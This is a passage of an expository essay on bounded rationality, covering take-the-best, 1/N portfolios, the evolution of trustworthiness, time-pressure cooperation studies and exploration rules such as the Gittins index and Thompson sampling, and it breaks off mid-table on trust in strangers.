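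If A's machine gains a tenth state, she will use it to defect at the end, and cooperation in every round is no longer an equilibrium. Her limited memory had the same effect as a binding promise. The farmer who was about to move away would have benefited from such a limit, because her neighbour would have helped her if she had been unable to plan to break her word.

Neyman's general result covers machines with many more states than there are rounds. A long enough game has equilibria in which players average almost as much as they would by always cooperating. They can do this by agreeing on complicated patterns of play that use up the memory they would need to count to the end.

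This is unlikely to be why people cooperate in short experiments. Embrey and colleagues' subjects learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, so they could evidently count eight rounds. The model also limits only the machines, not the players who choose them. Those players know the length of the game and can work out the best reply to any machine the opponent might use, so the model doesn't describe agents who have trouble finding the best option.

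### Good thinking that leads to a bad choice

Thorstad asks what we should conclude when a sensible method produces a poor choice. Suppose a woman needs a hotel room for a conference and decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books one that barely meets her standards and costs almost $150. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. Satisficing, or taking the first option that meets her standards, was a reasonable way to find a room, but was it rational to book this one?

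Simon's definition of procedural rationality suggests that her choice was rational, because it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this definition counts too many choices as rational. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. A person who bets on 10 cents has reasoned badly and made a bad bet, even though it may be rational to trust quick answers in general because checking them all would take too long. Gauthier's Inheritance Principle has a similar problem with dispositions.

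We could instead lower the standard for acts. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when a better act is available. This is attractive for a shopper who would otherwise have to spend half an hour comparing expensive vinegars. It is less attractive when she can see that one bottle is better and cheaper than another, because she would lose nothing by choosing the better one.

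Thorstad's own solution is to judge the act and the thinking separately, much as Parfit did with acts and dispositions. The woman's search for a room was rational, but it led her to an irrational booking. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth. Thorstad thinks this sounds paradoxical only because Knight uses one word to judge both the thinking and the act. Separating the two also helps with the regress, because the saver can ask whether a tenth of her income is the right amount, or whether her rule of thumb is a good one, without first settling every question above it.

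If we judge thinking separately, we can still use expected utility to judge it. Many economists do so when they describe people with limited minds as maximisers who face extra constraints, and Lieder and Griffiths do so when they rank methods. Simon accepted part of this, writing in 1955 that we usually need a broader standard to compare two ways of deciding, one that covers both. But he denied that we can rescue the old theory just by adding to it the time and effort that computation takes, because the agent generally doesn't know how much that will be.

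The search for offers supports both sides. We could say that a standard of 0.6 loses only 0.05 because we knew how the offers were distributed. Someone who doesn't know can't rank the standards unless she first assigns probabilities to the possible distributions, as Rothschild's shopper does. The job seeker with minimum standards for salary, climate and pleasant work is a harder case. To calculate the expected utility of her method, a theorist would have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth to her. If she has no answer herself, her method has no single expected utility, but she can still use it to find a job.

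## When do simple rules and evolved dispositions do better than calculation?

Satisficing and other short cuts save effort, and Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that they often do so without losing accuracy. In their view, a rule that ignores most of the available information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it, even when gathering and processing that information takes no effort.

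Baseball fielders use simple methods to catch a fly ball. One of these works once the ball is high in the air. The player fixes her eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays the same. This takes her to where the ball comes down, without the calculation she could in principle make from the ball's speed, angle and spin and from the wind.

Gigerenzer and Brighton call the study of such rules the study of ecological rationality. On this view, a way of deciding is rational when it succeeds in the environment where it is used. The fielder's rule is good for catching high balls, whether or not her preferences satisfy any axioms. Success can seem to conflict with consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions models in which the foods available to an animal now are a sign of what it will find next. Its choice between two foods may then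 depend on what else is available, and it can get the most food overall by choosing in a way that violates transitivity. A defender of the axioms can reply that a berry is a different option when nuts are about to run out, but the animal does well under either description.

### Deciding on one good reason

The best-studied rule of this kind is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. It is a method for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person relies on cues, which are facts that are either true or false of each city. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when it gives one at all. If the larger city is the one with a top-league football team in 90% of the pairs where only one city has such a team, the validity of that cue is 90%. The rule has three steps:

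1. Look up the most valid cue you haven't yet used.
2. If it is true of only one city, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
3. Choose the city of which the cue is true. If you run out of cues, guess.

Suppose someone has to compare these two cities:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National capital** | 100% | No | No |
| **Top-league football team** | 90% | Yes | No |
| **Regional capital** | 80% | No | Yes |
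| **University** | 75% | No | Yes |

The first cue doesn't separate the cities, but the second does, so she chooses A without looking at the rest. If she instead counted the cues in favour of each city, a method called tallying, she would choose B. She would also choose B if she weighed the cues as independent evidence. The football team favours A by odds of 9 to 1, while the other two cues favour B by 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, or 12 to 1 when multiplied. But regional capitals may be more likely to have universities. If so, these two cues partly repeat each other, and multiplying their odds gives them too much weight.

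In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with tallying and with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. Using 20 real data sets on matters such as school dropout rates, they fitted each method to half of the data and tested its predictions on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best made the most accurate predictions on average. It looked up only 2.4 cues per comparison, while the other methods looked up 7.7. Expert audiences asked to guess the result beforehand typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

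There are stronger competitors than regression. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network and other machine-learning methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when they had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but lost when they had learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that this test included cities the methods had already seen, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

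### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

A method can give different answers when applied to different samples from the same environment. Its bias is the distance between its average answer over many samples and the truth. Its variance measures how much its answers differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

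Suppose two funds have true average returns of 9% and 7% a year, and each fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One investor ignores past returns and assumes that both funds earn 8%. She is off by one point for each fund, so her squared error is 1. Another investor uses each fund's average over the last ten years. His estimates are unbiased, but their variance, which is also his expected squared error, is 20²/10 = 40. He would need 400 years of data to match her accuracy. But her assumption has to be roughly right. If she had assumed that both funds earn nothing, her squared errors would be 81 and 49, both larger than his 40.

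Flexible methods usually have less bias and more variance, because they can fit both real and accidental patterns in a sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days.

Take-the-best seems to succeed for the same reason. A more careful version of the rule recalculates the validity of the remaining cues each time a cue fails to separate the cities, using only the pairs that are still tied. This version fits known cases better, but on the city problem it predicted new cases no better than the complex methods did, and worse than the original rule. Each recalculation relies on fewer cases, so the order of cues varies more between samples.

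### Splitting money equally

Investing offers a direct comparison between a simple rule and maximisation. Since the 1950s, finance theorists have advised investors to estimate each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. The simple alternative, the 1/N rule, is to put the same amount into each of N assets.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets, and none was consistently better than 1/N, the rule of dividing money equally among the N available assets. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), illustrates how an error in estimating returns can distort the calculation. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, carry the same risk, and nearly always move together, so the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. But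 if an investor mistakenly estimates that the first asset returns 9%, the calculated portfolio puts 635% of her money into it, funded by borrowing and selling holdings of the second worth 535%. DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that with 25 assets the standard method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split, while investors typically use 60 or 120.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. The table shows their Sharpe ratios for the standard method. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, so higher is better.

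| Assets | Equal split | Optimised on the last 10 years | Optimised on all earlier data | Best portfolio in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **11 US sector portfolios** | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| **11 US industry portfolios** | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| **9 international indexes** | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| **3 broad US portfolios** | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| **21 US portfolios, mostly by company size and value** | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
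| **The same with 3 more** | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

With ten years of data, the standard method did worse than an equal split on the first four sets and better on the last two, but only the shortfall on the industry portfolios and the gain on the last set were statistically significant. The standard method usually did better with more data. Across all the models, Gelmini and Uberti found more cases than the original study in which optimising beat an equal split, perhaps because markets had become more volatile, but no model won on every set. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that an equal split approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives all the returns and the other risks cancel out. They also find that investors with few assets can do better by combining an equal split with an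 optimised portfolio.

These findings count against a way of estimating returns more than against maximising expected utility. Someone who starts out believing that the assets are much alike, and revises that belief only slowly as data come in, will maximise expected utility by holding close to equal amounts. Her initial belief moves her towards equal shares, as the bias in the simple rule does. But expected utility theory doesn't require her to start with that belief, and an investor who simply splits her money equally needs no estimates. Several of the models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested also allowed for errors in the estimates.

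### Who chooses the rule?

The investor still has to know that an equal split suits her assets. Similarly, someone who uses take-the-best has to know which cues are most valid, and learning this may take more work than the rule saves. The count of 2.4 cues doesn't include that work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

It is also hard to predict in general where a rule will work. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment in which the cues were unrelated and each one outweighed all those below it. Take-the-best has no bias there, but it still predicted worse than the version that keeps recalculating validities, because its variance was higher. In a second artificial environment, with strongly related cues, the original rule predicted better. If theorists need simulations to discover this, we can hardly expect an ordinary person to choose between the two versions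 by reasoning about her surroundings.

Which rule does better also depends on how we measure success. On the last set of assets in the table, the optimised portfolio had more than twice the Sharpe ratio of the equal split. But Gelmini and Uberti also calculated the safe return that an investor with a certain attitude to risk would find just as good as each portfolio. By that measure, the optimised portfolio was worth 0.34% a month and the equal split 0.80%. Both measures use the same data, so an investor can decide which rule did better only by asking how much she cares about return and risk, which is what expected utility theory was designed to represent. This problem doesn't arise with a rule for comparing cities, but only because everyone agrees that the goal is to name the larger one.

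The difficulty of choosing a rule is less serious if people and animals don't choose their rules. A peahen looks at three or four peacocks and mates with the one that has the most eyespots on his tail. She doesn't need to have compared this method with others, because natural selection can favour peahens whose methods work. Selection might similarly shape what people want, including whether they want to be trustworthy.

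### How trustworthiness could spread

The economist Werner Güth and the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt developed the indirect evolutionary approach to study this. In this approach, people choose rationally given their preferences, but their material success determines which preferences become more common. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt apply the approach to a trust game between strangers who never meet again.

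Their argument is easiest to follow with Fetchenhauer and Dunning's payoffs. The trustor keeps $5 or hands it over. If he hands it over, the trustee receives $20 and either returns $10 or keeps it all. Suppose that some people have a conscience, which makes keeping everything feel as bad as losing more than $10. They return $10, and everyone else keeps the full $20. Conscience affects people's choices, but their success depends only on dollars. Everyone is a trustor half the time and a trustee the other half, and a conscience makes no difference to a trustor, so the type that earns more as a trustee will spread.

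If trustors can recognise a trustworthy person at no cost, they trust only those with a conscience. Trustworthy trustees then earn $10 and the others earn nothing, so trustworthiness spreads until everyone has it.

If trustors can't tell the types apart, they have to rely on the share of trustworthy people in the population, p. A risk-neutral trustor hands over her money when 10p is more than 5, that is, when more than half the population is trustworthy. But then she trusts everyone, and untrustworthy trustees earn $20 while trustworthy ones earn $10. The trustworthy share therefore falls until it is below half, and trustors stop trusting. From then on, trustees earn money only when someone trusts by mistake. The untrustworthy gain more from these mistakes, so trustworthiness eventually dies out.

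The most interesting case is the one in between, where a trustor can find out her partner's type by paying a cost, C. If she pays, she gets $10 from a trustworthy partner and keeps her $5 otherwise, for an average of

10p + 5(1 − p) − C = 5 + 5p − C

If she doesn't pay to check, she gets $5 by never trusting or an average of $10p by always trusting. Paying is better than never trusting when p is above C/5, and better than always trusting when p is below 1 − C/5. If checking costs $1, it is worth paying for when between 20% and 80% of people are trustworthy. Below that range she probably won't find a trustworthy person, and above it she can safely trust without checking.

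When between 20% and 80% of the population is trustworthy, trustors check, so trustworthy people do better and their share rises to 80%. Above 80%, nobody checks, so untrustworthy people do better and the trustworthy share falls back to 80%. Below 20%, nobody checks or trusts, and trustworthiness slowly disappears. The population therefore ends up with either 80% trustworthy people or none, depending on where it started.

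| Cost of checking | Checking pays when the trustworthy share is | Trustworthy share in the end, if it starts above the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| **$0** | Between 0% and 100% | 100% |
| **$0.50** | Between 10% and 90% | 90% |
| **$1** | Between 20% and 80% | 80% |
| **$2** | Between 40% and 60% | 60% |
| **$2.50 or more** | Never | 0% |

Checks can also be unreliable. Suppose everyone gets a free impression of their partner that is right 80% of the time. If trustors go by these impressions, trustworthy people earn an average of 0.8 × $10 = $8 and the others earn 0.2 × $20 = $4, so trustworthiness can spread. If the impressions are right only 60% of the time, trustworthy people earn $6 and the others earn $8, so it can't. A trustor would still be right to use these less accurate impressions when about half the population is trustworthy, but impressions protect trustworthiness only if they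 are right more than two thirds of the time. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had a similar problem, since they needed to recognise one another several times as often as others exploited them.

This approach partly answers the complaint that a theorist can put any motive into the utility function. A conscience belongs there only if people who have one can survive among people who don't. But the constraint is weak until someone measures the cost of checking, because with these payoffs the model can produce any share of trustworthy people from just over 50% to 100%, as well as zero. The repayment rates of 62% to 90% in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments fit the model, but almost any majority would have fit too.

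Berninghaus and colleagues also ask what happens if people calculate less. In one version, people inherit the habit of checking instead of choosing when to check. The population then tends to cycle. When most people are trustworthy, checking is a waste of money and the habit becomes rarer. Cheats then prosper until checking is worth the money again. Two other versions are the extremes, in which people either inherit everything, including whether to trust, or choose everything, even whether to have a conscience. All the versions allow a population without trust and, if checking is cheap and reliable enough, one that mixes trustworthy people and cheats. So a rational choice model's correct prediction of behaviour is weak evidence that people reached it by calculating. Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that we need separate evidence about how people decide, and they expect the truth to lie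 between the extremes.

### When people stop to calculate

In *Trust and Adaptive Rationality*, Rompf proposes that whether a person calculates depends on the situation. In what he calls the automatic mode, she recognises a familiar situation and follows the routine that goes with it. She may trust someone without noticing that she is taking a risk. In the rational mode, she considers what might go wrong and whether trusting is worth it.

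Four factors determine which mode she uses: whether she has the opportunity to think, how much is at stake, how readily a familiar routine comes to mind, and how much effort thinking would take. We can combine them in a rough calculation. Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow a $60 drill. There is a 10% chance that her usual routine of lending things to neighbours is wrong here and, if it is, a 50% chance that thinking would reveal it. Thinking is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $60 = $3. If avoiding the effort is worth $5 to her, she lends the drill without thinking further. If the neighbour asks for her $10,000 car, the same calculation gives $500, so she stops to think. The calculation describes when the risk would draw a well-adapted person's attention. She doesn't do it herself, since that would already be a way of stopping to think.

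This account could explain why many trustors in experiments never looked up how much their partner stood to gain by cheating, and why the odds affected their trust less than their bets. But as with the effort of thinking in the previous section, it explains little unless someone measures the strength of a routine separately.

### Does intuition favour cooperation?

"Spontaneous giving and calculated greed" (2012), by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, argues that cooperation becomes a habit because people mostly deal with others they will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits them. In a one-off game with strangers, their first impulse should therefore be to cooperate, and they should become more selfish if they have time to notice that this situation is different.

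To test this, the researchers put people in groups of four and let each decide how much money to contribute to a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each dollar returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, while others had to wait at least that long. Those who had to hurry contributed more.

Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017, following a plan they had registered in advance. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure, as a percentage of the money they could give.

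| | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | 8.6 points more | 0.4 points less |
| **Only those who obeyed the time limit** | 15.3 points more | 10.4 points more |

The two rows of the replication differ so much because about 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while fewer than 8% of the others answered too early. Excluding these people removes most of one group and hardly anyone from the other. Suppose that a third of people naturally decide fast and give 60% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 45%, so that the average is 50%. If we count only the people who met the deadline, we will find that they gave 10 points more than the group that waited, even though hurrying changed nobody's decision. Comparing all participants avoids this error, but it may understate a real effect because so many of those under pressure missed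 the deadline.

Reviews of the wider evidence conflict. Rand combined 67 studies in "Cooperation, Fast and Slow" (2016) and found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, in games where cooperating could bring no later benefit. In "The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited" (2020), Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, they found no clear effect of time pressure, distraction or mental tiredness. The instruction to rely on emotion may also suggest to participants that the experimenter hopes they will be generous, so the six experiments are weak evidence that intuition increases cooperation.

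It is therefore doubtful that people are generally more cooperative when they don't stop to think, and Rompf's account doesn't require them to be. If the situation determines which routine people follow, hurrying should make them more cooperative when the routine is to help and less cooperative when it is to compete. An experiment could test this by presenting the same payoffs to some people as a favour and to others as a contest, and varying the time allowed for the decision within each group.

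## What should an agent do when it can learn only by acting?

People often learn about an option only by taking it. Suppose a woman plays a trust game with the same partner for n rounds. In each round she can keep $5 or trust him with it. A reliable partner always returns $10, and an unreliable one never returns anything. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that he is reliable, and she values every dollar equally.

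In a single round, trusting him is worth 0.4 × $10 = $4, so she does better to keep the $5. A myopic maximiser chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in the current round and ignores what the choice would teach her. If she chooses this way, she will never trust him, so she will never get any evidence about him and will have the same reason to refuse in the hundredth round as in the first.

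She could instead trust him once and continue only if he repays her. If he is reliable, she gets $10 in every round. If he isn't, she gets nothing in the first round and $5 in each of the others. Her expected total in dollars is

0.4 × 10n + 0.6 × 5(n − 1) = 7n − 3

Suppose an agent has $5 in each of n rounds and can either keep it or entrust it to a partner. A reliable partner always returns $10 and an unreliable one always returns nothing, but she can learn which he is only by trusting him. If there is a 40% chance that he is reliable, trusting him in the first round costs her an average of $1. It also gains her an average of $2 in each later round, because she can continue if he proves reliable and keep her money if he doesn't. Trying him once is therefore better than never trusting him if there are at least two rounds. With these payoffs, it is worth trying a partner when the chance that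 he is reliable is above 1/(n + 1).

| Rounds | Never trusts | Trusts once, then adjusts | Trying him pays if the chance that he is reliable is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $5 | $4 | 50% |
| **2** | $10 | $11 | 33% |
| **5** | $25 | $32 | 17% |
| **10** | $50 | $67 | 9% |

Exploration means choosing an option partly for what one will learn from it, and exploitation means choosing the option that looks best so far. Future rounds matter here because the woman can use what she finds out. Her partner's behaviour is fixed, whereas in the earlier explanations of cooperation, future rounds mattered because they gave the partner a reason to behave well.

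### A simulation of bargaining

In *Rationality in context*, Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020) used a simulation to argue that agents who maximise expected utility can undermine their own success. Their 100 agents meet in random pairs to divide a surplus worth 4 a round. Each demands either 3 or 1. If both demand 3, neither gets anything, and they bargain again in the next round. If one demands 3 and the other demands 1, each gets what she demanded in that round and every remaining round of the match. If both demand 1, they get 2 each. A match lasts between 10 and 20 rounds, depending on the setting, and then everyone changes partners.

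An agent's only decision is how long to hold out. If she outlasts her partner, she learns exactly when he gave in, but if she gives in first, she learns only that he would have held out longer.

Suppose she gives in after three rounds of a ten-round match. She gets 1 in each of the last seven rounds, for a total of 7. If her partner was about to give in one round later, she could have had 3 in each of the last six rounds, or 18. If he was never going to give in, holding out would have brought her nothing. She sees the same thing in both cases, so she can't tell which kind of partner she had.

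The simulation started with 20 agents of each of five types:

| Type | How long it holds out |
|---|---|
| **MaxEU** | As long as maximises its expected income from this match, given its current beliefs |
| **Experimenter** | The same as MaxEU in 90% of matches, and to the end in the other 10% |
| **Maximax** | Always to the end |
| **Maximin** | Gives in at once |
| **Increase–decrease** | One round longer after winning a match, one round less after losing |

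All agents begin by treating every degree of toughness as equally likely. After each match, the agents who use their beliefs give their old beliefs a weight of 90% and the new evidence a weight of 10%. An observation therefore loses about two thirds of its influence over the next ten matches. Discounting old evidence makes some sense because other agents are changing their behaviour too, but it means that an agent has to keep exploring.

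Experimenters earned more than MaxEU agents in every setting that Klein and colleagues tested. Maximax agents sometimes earned even more, depending on the length of the matches and the mix of types. The results were similar when the researchers doubled the length of the runs and counted only what agents earned in the second half, so the MaxEU agents' poor results weren't due to their initial beliefs.

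Experimenters might have done better because holding out is itself profitable, regardless of what they learn from it. To check this, Klein and colleagues added a control type, NoLearnex, which also holds out to the end in 10% of matches but ignores the information from them. Experimenters earned significantly more than this type. Since the two differ only in what they learn from those matches, the information must account for the difference.

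But the control type also earned more than MaxEU agents, so information isn't the whole explanation. Holding out at random was itself better than MaxEU agents' choices. Klein and colleagues attribute this to MaxEU agents' mistaken beliefs, since an agent who often gives in first gets little precise evidence about tougher opponents and may underestimate what she could gain by outlasting them.

### Earning the most and staying solvent

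In a second experiment, agents started with savings between 5 and 20 and paid a fixed cost of living each round. Klein and colleagues removed agents who ran out of money and replaced them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.

When the cost of living was between 0.3 and about 1.1, the Maximin agents were the most likely to survive, although they had the lowest average income. By giving in at once, they got at least 1 in every round, while the others could earn almost nothing for several matches in a row. Above about 1.2, this safe income no longer covered the cost of living, and the Maximin agents died out. At about 1.4, the number of Experimenters rose sharply.

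The researchers then gave some agents 50 extra units at the start. At moderate costs, these rich agents of every type survived about equally well, so they could hold out for better terms. Among the poor agents, the cautious types survived but earned little. The gap in average wealth between rich and poor grew from 50 to 85.

Klein and colleagues conclude that what is rational depends on an agent's circumstances, a view they compare with ecological rationality. But expected utility theory can accommodate the finding about survival. MaxEU agents maximise their expected *income* and give no extra weight to going broke. An agent who considered bankruptcy a disaster would assign it a very low utility, and might then give in at once when poor but hold out when rich. The finding does show that an agent may be too poor to explore, because she has to survive the rounds in which she learns that an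 option is bad.

### The reply from lifetime utility

The finding about information also depends on the period over which agents maximise expected utility. The sum that favoured trusting the partner once was itself an expected utility calculation for a plan covering all n rounds. MaxEU agents do worse than they could because they choose for one match at a time. An agent who maximised expected utility over her whole life would count the value of better beliefs in later matches, and would explore whenever she expected to gain more from those beliefs than she would lose by exploring.

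Such calculations are difficult. The standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines whose payouts the player doesn't know. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) quotes a story about a well-known researcher who, when told that someone had solved it, replied that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that a large class of these problems has a simple solution. The agent gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index, and always takes the option with the highest one.

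To find the index, we ask what guaranteed payment would be just as good as the uncertain option, if the agent could try the option first and switch to the payment later. Suppose the woman may play with her partner indefinitely, with a chance δ of another round after each one. Let p be the chance that he is reliable and s the guaranteed payment per round. Taking the payment from the start is worth s/(1 − δ). If she tries her partner first, she gets $10 a round if he is reliable, and otherwise gets s from the second round on. The two are equally good when

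s/(1 − δ) = p × 10/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × δs/(1 − δ)

which gives

s = 10p/[1 − δ(1 − p)]

When p is 0.4 and there will be no second round, the index is $4, which is what he returns on average. The index rises to $5.71 if the chance of another round is 50%, and to $8.70 if it is 90%. At 90%, she should try him even if she could have $8 a round for certain.

The index can also favour an option with a lower average. Suppose another possible partner has only a 15% chance of being reliable, but would return $20 every round if he is. His average return in a single round is $3, less than the first partner's. But with a 90% chance of another round, his index is $12.77, so she should try him first. If he turns out to be unreliable, she has lost only one round, whereas a reliable partner would return $20 each round for as long as they play.

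Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has an offer of 10 and can inspect two other offers at a cost of 1 each. The first is worth 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. The second is worth 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. She can take only one of the three offers.

If she could inspect only one, she should choose the first, which has an expected value of 11 after costs, compared with 10.6 for the second. But since she can inspect both, she should start with the second and inspect the first only if the second is worthless. This yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order. Ranking the offers by their indices, 13 for the second and 12 for the first, gives the right order without comparing whole plans. Looking only one step ahead loses little here, but Scully and Terenin report that in other cases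 an agent who does so can do worse by any amount.

### When the best plan is out of reach

The index gives the best plan only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that trying one option teaches the agent nothing about the others. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, describe a manager who hires several people on probation and watches how they perform. Two possible teams may share a member, so she learns something about one by observing the other, and the index no longer applies. A best plan exists, but with four or more people to choose from, nobody can calculate it except in very special cases.

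The bargaining simulation has the same difficulty. An agent who outlasts her partner learns how she would have done with many other degrees of toughness, and the other agents are learning too. She should maximise her expected utility over all future matches, but she may have no way to do it.

The agent might then do what looks best now. One of Francetich and Kreps's examples shows how badly this can go. Each day a person decides which of two tools to carry, and each tool she carries costs 1. The first always earns 5. The second earns 10 on a good day and 1 on a bad day. If she carries both, she uses whichever earns more. She thinks there is a 90% chance that one day in ten is good and a 10% chance that nine days in ten are good.

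Carrying only the first tool brings 4 a day after costs, carrying both brings an average of 3.9, and carrying only the second brings 1.62. A myopic maximiser carries the first tool every day and learns nothing about the second. If good days are common, she could earn an average of 8.1 a day with the second tool alone. She could discover this by carrying both for a while, at an average cost of 0.1 a day.

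If she is 99% sure that good days are rare, even planning for one more observation won't help her. A single good day would lower her confidence only to about 92%, and she would still prefer the first tool. The observation therefore seems worthless, and she never makes it. Two good days in a row would change her mind. A sufficiently patient maximiser would take this into account and try the second tool.

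Several simple rules avoid this trap. With Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to the probability she assigns it, and does what would be best if it were true. The woman in the trust game would have a 0.4 chance of trusting her partner in each round until she first did so, and would then know whether to keep trusting him. Over ten rounds she would earn an average of about $64, compared with $67 for the best plan and $50 for the myopic maximiser. Another rule is to act on the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible. If the hypothesis is true, the agent does well, and if it is false, she gets evidence against it.

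Francetich and Kreps show that Thompson sampling eventually leads to the highest possible average payoff, and that the optimistic rule does so under certain conditions. But an agent following either rule can lose a lot in the meantime, because it doesn't consider how badly an option will do if the chosen hypothesis is false. Under the optimistic rule, it may choose an option that is slightly better than another if its hopes are correct but disastrous if they are not. In simulations where later payoffs counted for less than earlier ones, these rules sometimes did worse than rules that compared the losses from exploring with the gains.

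An agent who discounts later payoffs may be right to stop experimenting before she knows which option is best. Even if she follows the optimal plan, she may settle permanently on a worse option, because learning more would mean giving up too much payoff now. So someone who never discovers a better option hasn't necessarily chosen badly.

People seem to explore selectively. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants learned about a simulated environment by choosing between better-known and lesser-known options. They generally chose the lesser-known one, but preferred the better-known one when they were most uncertain overall. This gave them less information, yet they decided faster and learned just as well. The paper suggests that this pattern saves mental effort, much as Lieder and Griffiths' theory would predict.

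Klein and colleagues' criticism therefore holds only as a point about advice. Expected utility theory implies that agents should explore, and it provides a standard for comparing rules of exploration. But when an agent can't calculate the best plan, the theory doesn't specify which rule she should use, and following its formula one step at a time may be one of the worst rules.

### What people never learn about strangers

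People may underestimate strangers because they seldom find out when they were wrong to distrust someone, as the section on trust mentioned. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. Some learned what the person had chosen only if they decided to trust, as in ordinary life. Others learned it whatever they decided, and a third group learned nothing. The psychologist Jeremy Dean reports the figures in *The Trust Gap*. The 120 participants saw 56 videos, and each time they could keep €7.50 or hand it over in the hope of getting back €15. They estimated that 52% of the people were trustworthy, while the true figure was 80%. Participants who received full feedback raised their estimate to 71% and trusted about 70% of the time.

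At the true rate, handing over €7.50 returned €12 on average, so refusing to trust was an expensive mistake. Full feedback reduced this mistake in the experiment, but we can't conclude that one-sided feedback caused it, because participants were already pessimistic when they arrived. Offering them money for accurate estimates didn't remove their pessimism.

Psychologie Aktuell mentions a rival explanation, that people underestimate others' honesty to avoid serious mistakes. This can't be a good policy in the experiment, where wrongly trusting someone and wrongly refusing each cost €7.50. It might have been useful where betrayal was much worse than a missed opportunity. But even there, a maximiser of expected utility could estimate people's honesty correctly and still refuse to trust them because she had so much to lose. Both explanations can be true, if people start out cautious and then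 never collect the evidence that would correct them.

The general mechanism is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) showed that anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against risky and unfamiliar options. She will try an option again if she overrates it, and so discover her mistake, but she will avoid an option she underrates and stay mistaken. She may therefore look as if she dislikes risk or change, even if she has no such preference.

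A learner can come to underestimate an option even if she never avoids it completely and only samples it less after poor results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes two samples of something whose true average value is zero. If they average more than zero, she takes ten more samples, and otherwise she takes only one more. If the first two average 1, she can expect the overall average to fall to 1/6 after ten more. If they average −1, she can expect one more sample to bring the overall average only to −2/3. When the samples have a standard deviation of 1, her final estimate is about −0.14 on average, and it is below zero 59% of the time.

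This learner averages what she has seen. A learner who updates her beliefs correctly avoids the bias on average, but Denrell proves that, under standard assumptions, most such learners still end up with estimates that are too low.

Suppose 100 people each move to a different town. In half the towns 80% of strangers repay trust, and in the other half only 20% do. Each newcomer knows this but doesn't know which kind of town she is in. She starts by trusting one stranger. If he cheats her, she never trusts anyone there again. If he repays her, she keeps trusting strangers until she knows which kind of town it is.

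| | Honest town | Dishonest town | Final belief that the town is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stranger repays** | 40 people | 10 people | 100% in honest towns, 0% in dishonest ones |
| **First stranger cheats** | 10 people | 40 people | 20% |

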